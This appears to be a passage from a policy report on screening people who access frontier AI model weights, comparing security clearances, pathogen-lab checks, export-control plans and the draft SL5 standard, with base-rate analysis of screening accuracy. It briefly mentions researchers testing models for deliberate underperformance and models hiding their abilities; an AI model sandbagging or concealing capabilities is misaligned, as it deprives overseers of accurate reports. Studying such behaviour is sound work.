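| BPSS | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions | Ordinary government work | No fixed period |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Adds a search of security service records | Posts near people, sites or material that terrorists might target | 3 years |
| Security Check (SC) | Adds credit history and a fuller criminal record | Regular access to Secret material | 5 years |
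| Developed Vetting (DV) | Adds a long personal interview, interviews with referees and a close review of finances | Regular access to Top Secret material | 10 years |

UK departments can accept a shorter period of UK residence if they can obtain good records from abroad, and they reserve some posts for British nationals. A French engineer who has worked in London for six years can often get Security Check (SC) clearance, whereas in the United States she could get only a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). Some allied governments also accept each other's clearances, which matters more for an international research body.

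The UK AI Security Institute is the government team that tests frontier models before release. In its job advertisements, it has asked for the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), and specified any higher clearance for individual posts. Some of the outsiders with the best access to frontier models therefore seem to have started work with checks well below Security Check (SC) clearance.

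### Why the system does not cover weights

Security clearances control access to classified information, and a company's model weights are normally not classified. Under the executive order on classification, US officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A model that a company trained with its own money, on computers it owns or rents, does not qualify, however dangerous it might be. Nuclear weapons design is an exception because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret regardless of who develops it. Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

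That leaves a few legal routes by which an AI company's staff, or visitors to its secure site, could go through government vetting.

People ordinarily get security clearances to do classified work. In May 2026 eight AI companies agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Employees who work on those networks need clearances, and a company that holds classified material on its premises also needs a facility clearance. To get one, the company must have a government sponsor, accept federal security rules, disclose foreign ownership or influence, and have senior managers who hold clearances.

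These requirements apply only to the classified work. An engineer who handles the commercial version of the same weights doesn't need a clearance for that, and the company can't sponsor her just as a precaution. Federal rules forbid contractors to request clearances to build up a reserve of cleared staff. The rule would also prevent a secure site from clearing a pool of outside researchers before anyone knows which model they will study.

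A university that does no classified work cannot sponsor its researchers for clearances. The developer could hire a visiting researcher as a consultant and sponsor her that way, if she had a classified task, but she would then depend on the company she had come to examine.

If a government agency acquired a copy of a model's weights and ran the secure site itself, perhaps at one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, it could classify the weights and sponsor clearances for the researchers who needed access. But officials would also decide which findings those researchers could publish.

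Congress could instead write a new law for unclassified weights, or agencies could investigate people without granting them clearances. Researchers already undergo a similar investigation when they apply for Special Sworn Status to work with confidential census records.

### The proposal in *AI Security Priorities*

The fullest recent case for adapting clearances to AI companies is in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda written mainly by staff of RAND and the security company Irregular. It points out that ordinary commercial checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment, and can't show that an applicant is vulnerable to blackmail or in touch with a foreign intelligence service. As evidence of the threat, it cites North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs in America, and a former Google engineer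 convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

Under the proposal, the government would either extend its clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles or carry out only selected parts of it, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing formal clearances. Both versions would have several levels, with each person's level determining which weights and systems they can access, and companies would repeat the checks when a person's access changes. According to the proposal, new laws may be necessary to give companies statutory authority, specify which firms must comply, and protect proprietary information that firms hand over.

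At a workshop, fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored the candidate priorities, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. Government background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance, where a national strategy to deter theft came first. The cost-effectiveness score also rewards work that others are neglecting, so tenth place roughly means that participants expected a modest gain for a modest effort. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring the firm business. This matters more for the recommendations on audits and red-teaming than for background checks.

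### NSPM-11 and its deadline

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, alongside shared threat intelligence, joint tests of defences and better protection for data centres.

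*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that a company can decline. An agency could also meet the deadline without vetting anybody. The memorandum mentions neither visiting researchers nor clearances for people who handle commercial weights. Another provision might cover them, since Trump also ordered officials to start setting up a "strategic reserve" of AI experts from outside government, whose members could in principle have a federal sponsor. Crowell & Moring observe that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve would work.

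The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026. It is not publicly known whether any company has received help with vetting since then. Part of the answer may be secret, because the president also ordered a classified annex.

Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, where an employer who commissions an investigative report on a job applicant must disclose what it covers and let the applicant request a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites testimony to a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because investigators do not want to give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. The article suggests that the government could remove this obstacle by keeping the sensitive material and sending the company only a recommendation. For the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's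 safeguards, it proposes that companies themselves adapt the SEAD 4 guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

### A clearance rule for code-breaking research

The US government has come closest to requiring clearances for AI research in the field of cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA) is considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and would let the agency see significant code-breaking results first, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

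The proposal covers a subject of research rather than access to weights, so a person could need a clearance to ask a model about encryption but not to copy the model. It still shows how clearances might spread into unclassified AI work and how people in the field would respond. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking, which he called a special case. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One source said that officials could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

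### Should everyone who can reach the weights hold a clearance?

Supporters of a general rule argue that the government should clear everyone who can reach frontier weights. They claim that foreign intelligence services want the weights and will use insiders to get them, that a theft would harm the whole country as well as the company, and that only a government can find the weaknesses such services exploit.

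There is good evidence for the threat. Besides the Google case, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees told reporters that they were not surprised (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026), and researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, 2026). That incident is evidence about insiders in general, not only those working for a foreign state.

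The harm from a theft depends partly on how far the stolen model is ahead of its rivals. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If that is right, clearing one person for Top Secret takes more than twice as long as the lead it is meant to protect. Defenders of the rule can answer that each new model gives thieves something new to steal, and that a thief could also remove the stolen model's safeguards. Both points have merit, but they support protecting the newest weights far more than protecting all of them.

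The argument for requiring clearances is weakest where it moves from government investigation to government clearance. A company can't search intelligence files, but an agency can search them and report back without declaring anyone fit for classified information, a lighter form of vetting that Gekker and colleagues describe. A clearance adds a formal status, a non-disclosure agreement and a requirement that the holder have classified work to do, none of which makes the search more thorough. Whether even a thorough search predicts betrayal is a separate and difficult question.

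"Everyone who can reach the weights" is also vague. It clearly covers an engineer with permission to copy the files, but arguably not a visitor who requests activations through an interface while the weights stay on a machine she can't access directly. A narrow definition might cover a few dozen people at each company and a broad one many hundreds, and the rule's costs rise with the number covered.

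Delay is the easiest of those drawbacks to measure. Someone who already holds a clearance can move between organisations within the Pentagon in about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council, so the long wait falls on people who are new to the system, as most academic safety researchers would be. Clearing a pool of researchers in advance would help, but it would need an exception to the rule against building reserves of cleared people.

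A citizens-only rule would also deprive companies of talent. About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a count that Just Security cites, and Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that most of the country's PhD-level AI talent is foreign-born. Neither figure measures how many people the rule would exclude, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens and some foreign-educated researchers always were. Even so, the number without citizenship must be large, and an LAA is too narrow to admit many of them. Some would presumably move to laboratories abroad.

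The secrecy objection applies especially to outside researchers, because they are there to report what they find. If officials classified the weights to justify the clearances, a researcher who discovered that a model hides its abilities might need permission to say so. The Trump administration's other arrangements with AI companies offer little reassurance. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the administration's process for advanced models remain confidential. Investigating researchers' backgrounds without classifying the weights avoids most of this problem.

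A clearance requirement would also give the government control over who may study the models. The government has an interest in what researchers find, because it buys AI for its armed forces and may criticise the companies. It could refuse or withdraw a clearance on grounds that the researcher can't fully see and courts seldom review. In 1954, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

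In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A firm that lost its classified contracts could lose the basis for its employees' clearances. Under a general clearance requirement, no one at the firm would then be allowed to handle its own model weights.

Supporters can reply that an elected government has a better claim than a company's security department to decide who gets access. That argument is fair for a weapons laboratory, but less convincing when the researcher's job is to check claims that the government itself relies on. As a compromise, an agency could run the investigation and send a recommendation to an independent panel, which would make the decision. The panel would probably follow a negative recommendation, however, unless the law also let a cleared judge or panel member examine the intelligence behind it.

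## Screening without a clearance

Governments and employers can investigate a person's background and decide whether she is fit for a particular job without giving her access to classified information. This kind of vetting goes further than accreditation, which mostly tests competence. It also avoids the main legal obstacle to clearing AI researchers, which is that companies' weights are not classified. The guiding rule is that the depth of the check should match the harm a person in the post could do. The US government already vets its own staff this way. Its *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a short guide to federal vetting, covers posts that could materially affect national security "with or without access to classified information".

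American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens have worked under a system of screening without clearances since 2003. Defence contractors and chip makers screen staff as part of their plans to protect export-controlled technology, and some lawyers want AI companies to do the same. The only screening standard for access to frontier model weights is a draft, which sorts jobs into five levels.

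### The pathogen check

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin that could do severe harm. Anyone who wants to work with them must pass a Security Risk Assessment by the FBI. The laboratory must also register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations, 36% of them academic and 17% commercial, so the check also covers many people outside government.

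An applicant fills in a form and gives fingerprints. According to the FBI's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* (2024), this takes about 90 minutes, travel included. Analysts then search criminal, immigration, terrorism and military records, Canadian police files and the bureau's own classified databases. It is a search of records, with no interviews. They compare the results with a fixed list of disqualifying facts, which appears in the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). A person fails if she

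- faces charges or has a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or is a fugitive;
- uses illegal drugs;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- has spent time in a mental institution after a formal commitment, or has a comparable court finding against her;
- left the armed forces with a dishonourable discharge;
- belongs to a terrorist organisation, or acts for one or for a government that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism;
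- is a citizen of a country on that list and not a permanent US resident.

Other laws add to the list people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorist crimes, of involvement with a violent organisation or of being a foreign power's agent. These categories rest on suspicion, so checking for them is less mechanical than checking for the others on the list. The FBI sends its result to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or denies access.

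Very few people fail. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, about 0.4%. The most common reason, which applied to seven of the 18, was being in the country unlawfully. The programme refused 12 people in 2020. From its start to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 people ineligible, just under 0.6%. These totals include renewals, so the share of individuals who ever fail must be somewhat higher. Because the list is public, people who would fail the check have little reason to apply, so the low rate does not show that the check is useless. It also does not show that everyone who passed is reliable.

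Monitoring continues after approval. The FBI receives an automatic notice when police arrest an approved person, and a Homeland Security database alerts it to certain new records on those born abroad. Everyone repeats the assessment every three years, an interval the government shortened from five years in 2011.

The system is also cheap. The FBI put its cost at about $266 per check, or some $800,000 for the 3,007 applications of fiscal year 2023. The public evidence on speed is old. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) reported that analysts were routinely finishing cases in 45 days or less. Applicants must be in the United States to apply, so at that pace a researcher who flew in for six weeks could spend the whole visit waiting.

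With a fixed list, unlike the whole-person judgement that officials make for a clearance, applicants can usually work out the answer in advance, and an official who dislikes someone's research has little room to refuse her. But a list is crude. It bars a person for a fraud conviction at nineteen, however long ago, and passes someone with ruinous gambling debts and a grudge. The select agent regulations partly make up for this with the most dangerous materials, known as Tier 1, by requiring the laboratory to assess each person's suitability before access and to keep assessing it afterwards. Tier 1 approval is common, held by 52% of registered organisations.

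The pathogen system's most useful feature for AI is its division of labour between officials and institutions. Just Security suggested that officials could keep counterintelligence material and send an AI company only a recommendation. The pathogen system has worked in much this way for two decades, at universities and private companies, for people who hold no clearance. It rests on acts of Congress that define the dangerous materials and require everyone who holds them to register, but no equivalent law covers model weights.

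### Technology control plans

Because US export law can apply to foreign staff inside the country, firms that employ foreign engineers often write a technology control plan, which sets out who may reach the controlled material and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's guidance lists six elements of such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. In their July 2026 article for Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel argue that every frontier AI company whose foreign staff might reach controlled information should have one.

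For the screening element they draw on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern American defence technology. Section 126.18 provides that nationality alone does not bar a person from access. An organisation can rely on a clearance from the government of the country where it operates, or it can screen its employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include

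- regular travel there;
- continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens;
- business or financial ties that are still active;
- other conduct suggesting that the person might pass technology on.

The rule presumes that someone with such contacts poses a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

The State Department wrote the section for foreign companies and international organisations that receive American defence technology and employ people of several nationalities. It covers their regular employees. An AI company in San Francisco could not use it to admit a foreign visitor without a licence, and can only borrow its test to assess risk.

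Khawam and Schnabel would scale the questions to a person's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted persons. Staff who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model could help with a biological or cyber attack, would go through the substantive-contacts review. The few who could move raw weights would face something close to the government's criteria for a clearance. The company would also log staff prompts to its internal models and the responses, because a model can generate controlled information on request, whereas in other industries that information sits in files and a firm can record who opened them.

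The test has the merit of judging people by what they do rather than by their nationality. But its wording is so broad that "continuing contact" with Chinese citizens covers anyone who phones her parents in Shanghai. Just Security cites a count by MacroPolo in which 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Family ties are an obvious route for pressure, but a reviewer who flagged every one would stop a large part of the field.

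The company also relies mostly on the employee's own answers. It can ask about travel and foreign bank accounts, but it has few ways to check what she says, and someone taking secret payments would not disclose them. The review is therefore better at identifying honest employees who are vulnerable to outside pressure than at catching dishonest ones. This is still useful, because the company can steer vulnerable employees away from the most sensitive work.

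### Five levels in the draft SL5 standard

The most detailed scheme written for AI companies is the personnel section of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft that the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, and security staff from several AI companies contributed. The draft is designed for the highest level on RAND's scale and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, years to prepare and up to $1 billion.

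A company following the draft would give every post a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the post comes to the protected models and the systems that guard them. The company would review the levels each year.

| Level | Background check | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | "Private SF-86"; repeated every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
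| SenL-2 | "Private SF-86" | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | "Private SF-86" | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and her referees | Also gives notice of travel and accepts that sensitive acts need a second person's approval |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Same as SenL-4; repeated every 13 months | Also follows special custodian procedures and accepts restrictions after leaving |

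The "Private SF-86" is a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, but the company checks the answers only against sources open to private firms. The company repeats the check when someone moves to a higher level or when its monitoring produces a warning. Monitoring becomes more intensive at each level. Staff re-sign their agreements at least once a year.

The frequent rescreening is a strength, since British accreditation lasts five years and the pathogen check lasts three. But parts of the scheme would have less force than the clearance rules they copy. Someone who lied on a company's version of the SF-86 would normally risk losing only her job, not federal prosecution. The restrictions after leaving would also be weaker for companies in California, where the law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, though a duty to keep secrets would still apply.

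The government reserves the SF-86 for national security posts, but under the draft even staff at the lowest level would fill in a private version. Each company would then hold records of its employees' debts, relatives and past troubles, which a foreign intelligence service would want. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A company could reduce this risk by collecting less information from people who have no access to the weights.

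### What a private screener may not see or ask

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) lets job applicants request a copy of an investigative report on them, which discourages confidential counterintelligence checks. The Act covers reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life that an employer buys from an outside firm, and it requires the employer to get the applicant's written consent.

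The Act also limits what the report may contain. A screening firm generally can't report an arrest that led to no conviction, or a conviction more than seven years after the case or the sentence ended. If a friend or neighbour says something damaging, the firm must try to confirm it with someone else who has direct knowledge, unless that friend or neighbour is the best possible source. An applicant can sue over a breach for $10,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater.

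Other state and federal laws narrow the inquiry further. The table compares what government investigators can learn with what an ordinary private employer in California can.

| Subject | Government investigators | Private employer in California |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on foreign contacts | The FBI searches its classified databases for the pathogen check | No access |
| Old felony conviction | Blocks access to pathogens, however old | A screening firm can usually report only the last seven years |
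| Arrest without a conviction | The clearance form asks about arrests | May neither ask about it nor use it |
| Cannabis | Use in the past year blocks access to pathogens | May not ask about past use |
| Mental health | A formal commitment blocks access to pathogens, and the FBI searches veterans' and military records | No medical questions before a job offer |
| Lie detector | Some agencies require a test for a clearance | Federal law forbids it for most private employers |

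A "Private SF-86" in California would therefore have to omit or shorten several of the SF-86's questions. The draft lists monitoring in California and Illinois, which restrict it heavily, among its unsolved problems.

Some of the limits disappear when a government demands the check. ICRAA lifts the seven-year rule if a regulator explicitly requires an employer to look further back, and California's cannabis rule does not cover jobs that need a federal background investigation. A federal rule requiring AI companies to screen certain staff would therefore let them lawfully learn more, even if no agency did the searching. More directly, Khawam and Schnabel propose that Congress override the state's procedural requirements only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

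Congress has good reason to be cautious about overriding an applicant's right to a copy of her assessment. The copy lets her discover that a screening firm has confused her with someone else, or that a former colleague has lied about her. A secret assessment removes that protection, and foreign-born researchers would bear most of the mistakes because the assessments would most often contain findings about them. If Congress did override the right, it could let an independent reviewer read the assessment on the applicant's behalf.

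The Act applies less clearly to visitors, because its employment provisions concern people whom a company is hiring, promoting or retaining. They may not cover a researcher who stays on her university's payroll. A careful company would probably ask for her written consent anyway.

### One visitor under each system

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher wants six weeks to test a model for deliberate underperformance. She needs to read the model's activations but never to move its weights. She is a French citizen already in the United States on a valid visa, she last used cannabis five years ago, and she spends part of every summer in Shanghai with her brother, who works for a state-owned company.

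She would almost certainly pass a check like the one for pathogens. Neither France nor China is on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, her cannabis use was too long ago to count, and her brother's employer would not disqualify her. Only a suspicion already in some agency's files would stop her. The result would be the same if she had asked to work with the raw weights, because the check has only one level. However, the pathogen rules treat a person as having access only if she possesses the material or can gain possession of it. Under a similar rule for weights, she would not need a check at all if she received activations through an interface from a machine she could not reach.

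With a technology control plan, the case centres on her brother. She would be querying an unreleased model, so the company would put her through the substantive-contacts review, and her summers in Shanghai count as regular travel to a country of concern. A sensible reviewer would ask what her brother does, whether she has other ties there, and whether anyone has shown an interest in her work. The company could then admit her on conditions, such as logging her queries and keeping her out of tests designed to draw weapons-related answers from the model. Her project does not need those tests. But if the company screened only foreign staff, as export law might lead it to do, an American colleague with a brother in the same position would face no questions about him.

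The SL5 draft would be the most demanding. The researcher is not a custodian of the weights, so SenL-5 would be excessive, but she works closely enough with them that a company might well choose SenL-4. She would fill in the private questionnaire, sit for an interview, supply referees whom the company would also interview, and report her foreign contacts and travel. The repeat checks, due every 13 to 18 months, would not affect a six-week stay.

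Passing would gain her little, because the draft allows only SenL-5 holders to move about the protected area unescorted. The rules on code would affect her more than the vetting. Under the draft, studies of a model's internals that need direct access to the weights run inside "weight enclaves", isolated systems where staff may not write code interactively and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. She could still prepare her experiments on the wider protected network, but those rules would slow exploratory work, however trustworthy she was.

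Her case suggests that vetting should depend on how the site is designed. If visitors only receive activations through an interface, a quick search of government records and a frank conversation about her brother might be enough. If they sit at machines that hold the weights, the interviews and continuing duties in the SL5 draft are easier to justify, though a company probably couldn't complete them properly for a six-week stay.

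### Whether private vetting can stop a state

The SL5 draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and says companies may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or a new law, to match the attacker it considers. It also gives this weakness as a reason to require two people to approve operations on the weights. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at frontier AI companies do not reach SL5 and probably won't before AI can automate AI research.

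Private screening may fail against a foreign intelligence service. A private screener checks documents, court records and referees, but a service with years to prepare can give its candidate a real degree, a real job and referees who will vouch for them. It can also approach someone who passed screening honestly long ago. An agency that monitors the service may notice a connection that no employer could find.

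The task force has since given the government a larger role in screening. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates the latest update to 4 June 2026. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a working version of the updated text, sets out two routes for vetting people who enter the weight enclaves unescorted. One is a formal partnership in which government investigators and adjudicators vet people under their own rules. The task force considers this the stronger option, but it needs a willing government and perhaps a new law. The other is the private system of Sensitivity Levels, which a company could adopt alone, though the task force writes that it "would benefit greatly from government information-sharing".

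The update does not settle whether private vetting is sufficient for SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still includes that question, along with how to screen people who are not US citizens, or who work in offices abroad, to an equivalent standard. That gap is serious for a site that expects visitors from many countries, because a screening firm may find court and employment records easily in one country but struggle to find them in another.

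A company could combine the two routes by running its own interviews and monitoring and leaving the search of intelligence files to a government agency, as Gekker and colleagues proposed. The searches would cost a few hundred dollars a person at the price the FBI pays for its pathogen checks. They would identify only people on whom an agency already had a file.

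## How well screening identifies people who will betray trust

Every form of vetting described so far depends on the assumption that what officials learn about a person before she enters helps predict what she will do inside. Nobody has published a test of this assumption on researchers who work with model weights. The nearest evidence comes from research on lie detectors, the histories of convicted spies, and two cases in which investigators accused a trusted employee of betraying an employer.

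### Why most flagged people are honest

Suppose a share *p* of applicants is hostile. A screening method catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones, who are its false positives. Of all applicants, a share *sp* is hostile and flagged, and a share *f*(1 − *p*) is honest and flagged. The proportion of flagged people who really are hostile is therefore

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

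When hostile applicants are rare, most of the people a screening method flags will be honest, unless the method almost never flags honest people by mistake.

The best-known worked example comes from the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee's review of the use of polygraphs to screen staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. A polygraph records bodily signs such as pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate. Examiners can make any such test stricter or more lenient, so the committee calculated results for both a strict and a lenient version. The last two rows below are derived from its figures.

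| | Strict test, set to catch most spies | Lenient test, set to spare honest staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies among those who pass | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

In the strict version, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16. The formula gives 0.0008 / 0.1606, so about one person in 200 who fails is a spy. In the lenient version, spies make up a larger share of those who fail, but only because it lets most of the spies through. The committee called the choice between the two versions unacceptable for the Energy Department.

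The strict test looks better from the other side. The share of hostile people among those who pass is

(1 − *s*)*p* / ((1 − *s*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)),

which comes to about 1 in 4,200. Before the test it was 1 in 1,000, so the site's operators have cut the risk from each person they admit by a factor of more than four. They have done it by refusing 16% of honest applicants.

The value of *p* for a frontier AI site is unknown, and what a failed test means depends heavily on it. The next table keeps *s* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.16.

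| Hostile applicants | Hostile people among those flagged | Hostile people among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 420 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 39 |

A secure site may attract more hostile applicants than a government laboratory does, because the weights are valuable and a foreign service can choose whom to send. However, visiting researchers usually come with publications and a supervisor who has known them for years. If a foreign service controlled one applicant in ten, a failed test would be serious evidence against someone, but if it controlled one in a thousand, a failed test would justify little more than further investigation.

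Whether refusing so many honest people is worthwhile depends on how much a theft would cost. If 1 in 1,000 applicants is hostile, the site turns away about 200 honest researchers for each hostile one it stops. Suppose a theft costs the developer $100 million, a figure between the reported computing costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and every hostile researcher would succeed if admitted. Screening then prevents $500,000 in losses for each honest researcher refused, which the developer would probably consider worthwhile. If the building's own controls would stop 99% of thefts, that falls to $5,000, probably less than the value of six weeks of a good safety researcher's work. These figures exclude the refused researchers' own losses and the harm a stolen model could do to the public, which might far exceed the developer's loss.

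To refuse fewer honest people, a site could give everyone who fails the strict test a second check and refuse only those who fail both. If the second check were as accurate as the first, the site would stop about 6 of the 10 spies instead of 8, but refuse about 256 honest people instead of 1,598. These figures hold only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, and a foreign service can prepare its candidate for both an interview and a records search. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods, but found no serious studies of how well combinations work.

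Having few applicants also makes it hard for a site to learn from experience. If a site gets 50 applicants a year and 1 in 1,000 is hostile, a hostile person would apply about once every twenty years. A director could use the strict test for a whole career, refusing eight honest people a year, without learning whether it worked.

### What the polygraph evidence can and cannot tell us about vetting

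The committee based its view of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies, most of them too weak to meet the usual funding standards of American science agencies. All 57 concerned specific incidents, typically a mock crime that some volunteers had committed and others had not. In those conditions examiners separated liars from truth-tellers much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Screening is harder because its questions are broader. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" concerns one fact, but a question about whether someone has ever revealed secret information may confuse an honest person who has a minor lapse on her conscience. The committee also worried that a trained spy could learn to control her responses.

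Examiners who test job applicants ask about past conduct to predict a different kind of conduct in the future. An agency that treats past drug use as a sign that someone will leak secrets needs a theory that connects the two, and evidence for it. The National Research Council found no explicit statement of such a theory.

The council reviewed polygraphs, so its accuracy figures don't apply to background investigations. Its criticism about the missing theory does apply, at least in part, because adjudicators who weigh an applicant's debts, drinking and foreign relatives are also predicting one kind of behaviour from another. They have more evidence than a polygraph examiner, since some spies did have heavy debts, but many loyal people have them too.

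The true values of *s* and *f* for background investigations are not publicly known. It is hard to see how anyone could measure them, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to prove that she was honest, and a spy who has escaped notice is counted as a success.

The pathogen check refuses about 0.4% of applicants, almost exactly the share who fail the lenient polygraph, so it cannot be wrongly excluding many honest scientists. But to catch most hostile applicants while refusing so few people, it would have to be far more accurate than a polygraph. Even if it caught every hostile applicant, and 1 in 1,000 applicants were hostile, more than three-quarters of the people it refused would be harmless.

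By testing only for specific causes, the Energy Department cut the number of employees subject to polygraphs from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Two commissions on security at the department and the FBI had recommended limiting the tests to people who could do grave damage. Such a limit makes a failed test more reliable only if spies are more common among the people still tested, but it puts fewer honest people under suspicion, and any spy it catches could have done more harm. The same reasoning supports the proposals to reserve the most intrusive checks at AI companies for people who can access raw weights.

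### When spies turned

In 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a retired sailor who had sold US Navy codes to the Soviet Union. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, reports that he spied for 20 years and counts 11 Americans arrested for espionage in 1985, a record at the time. The scandal led the Defense Department to set up a research centre on personnel security, which has studied American spies ever since.

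Most of the best-known spies worked honestly, as far as anyone knows, before they began.

| Spy | Employer and year of joining | Began spying | What led to the arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker | US Navy, 1955 | 1967 | His former wife told the FBI |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA, 1962 | 1985 | Colleagues compared his bank deposits with his meetings with Soviet officials |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI, 1976 | 1979 | The FBI bought a file from a former Russian intelligence officer |
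| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency, 1985 | Before she joined | Investigators matched clues about an unidentified Cuban agent to her |

An entry check in 1962 could not have found Ames's espionage, which started 23 years later. Montes's entry check might have found hers, because Cuba had recruited her before she applied, but she got the job. Both also passed later polygraph tests, Ames in 1986 and 1991, while he was working for Moscow, and Montes in 1994. The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph before his arrest.

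These four are famous because they did so much damage for so long, so they aren't a fair sample. But wider research has also found that few American spies took a job in order to spy, and that most of those with clearances received them before they started spying. An exact share is hard to give, partly because some of the people in the records never held a clearance.

Spies' motives are better documented. Taylor and Snow (1997) found in *Cold War Spies* that money was the most common motive among Americans who spied during the Cold War, and that ideology was considerably less common. Project Slammer, a US intelligence study based on interviews with imprisoned spies, described people who turned to espionage when a personal or financial crisis seemed to leave them no other way out. Ames, for instance, had run up debts during a divorce. Divided loyalties later became a more important motive,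 but 65% of American spies were still native born, according to a 2008 study by Herbig reported in Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy.

None of this research compares spies with loyal employees who had the same troubles. Even if most spies were short of money, it does not follow that most people short of money, or even one in a thousand of them, will spy. In the formula, the research gives some indication of *s* for a warning sign such as debt, but leaves *f* unknown. It also leaves out spies who have not been caught, who may be different.

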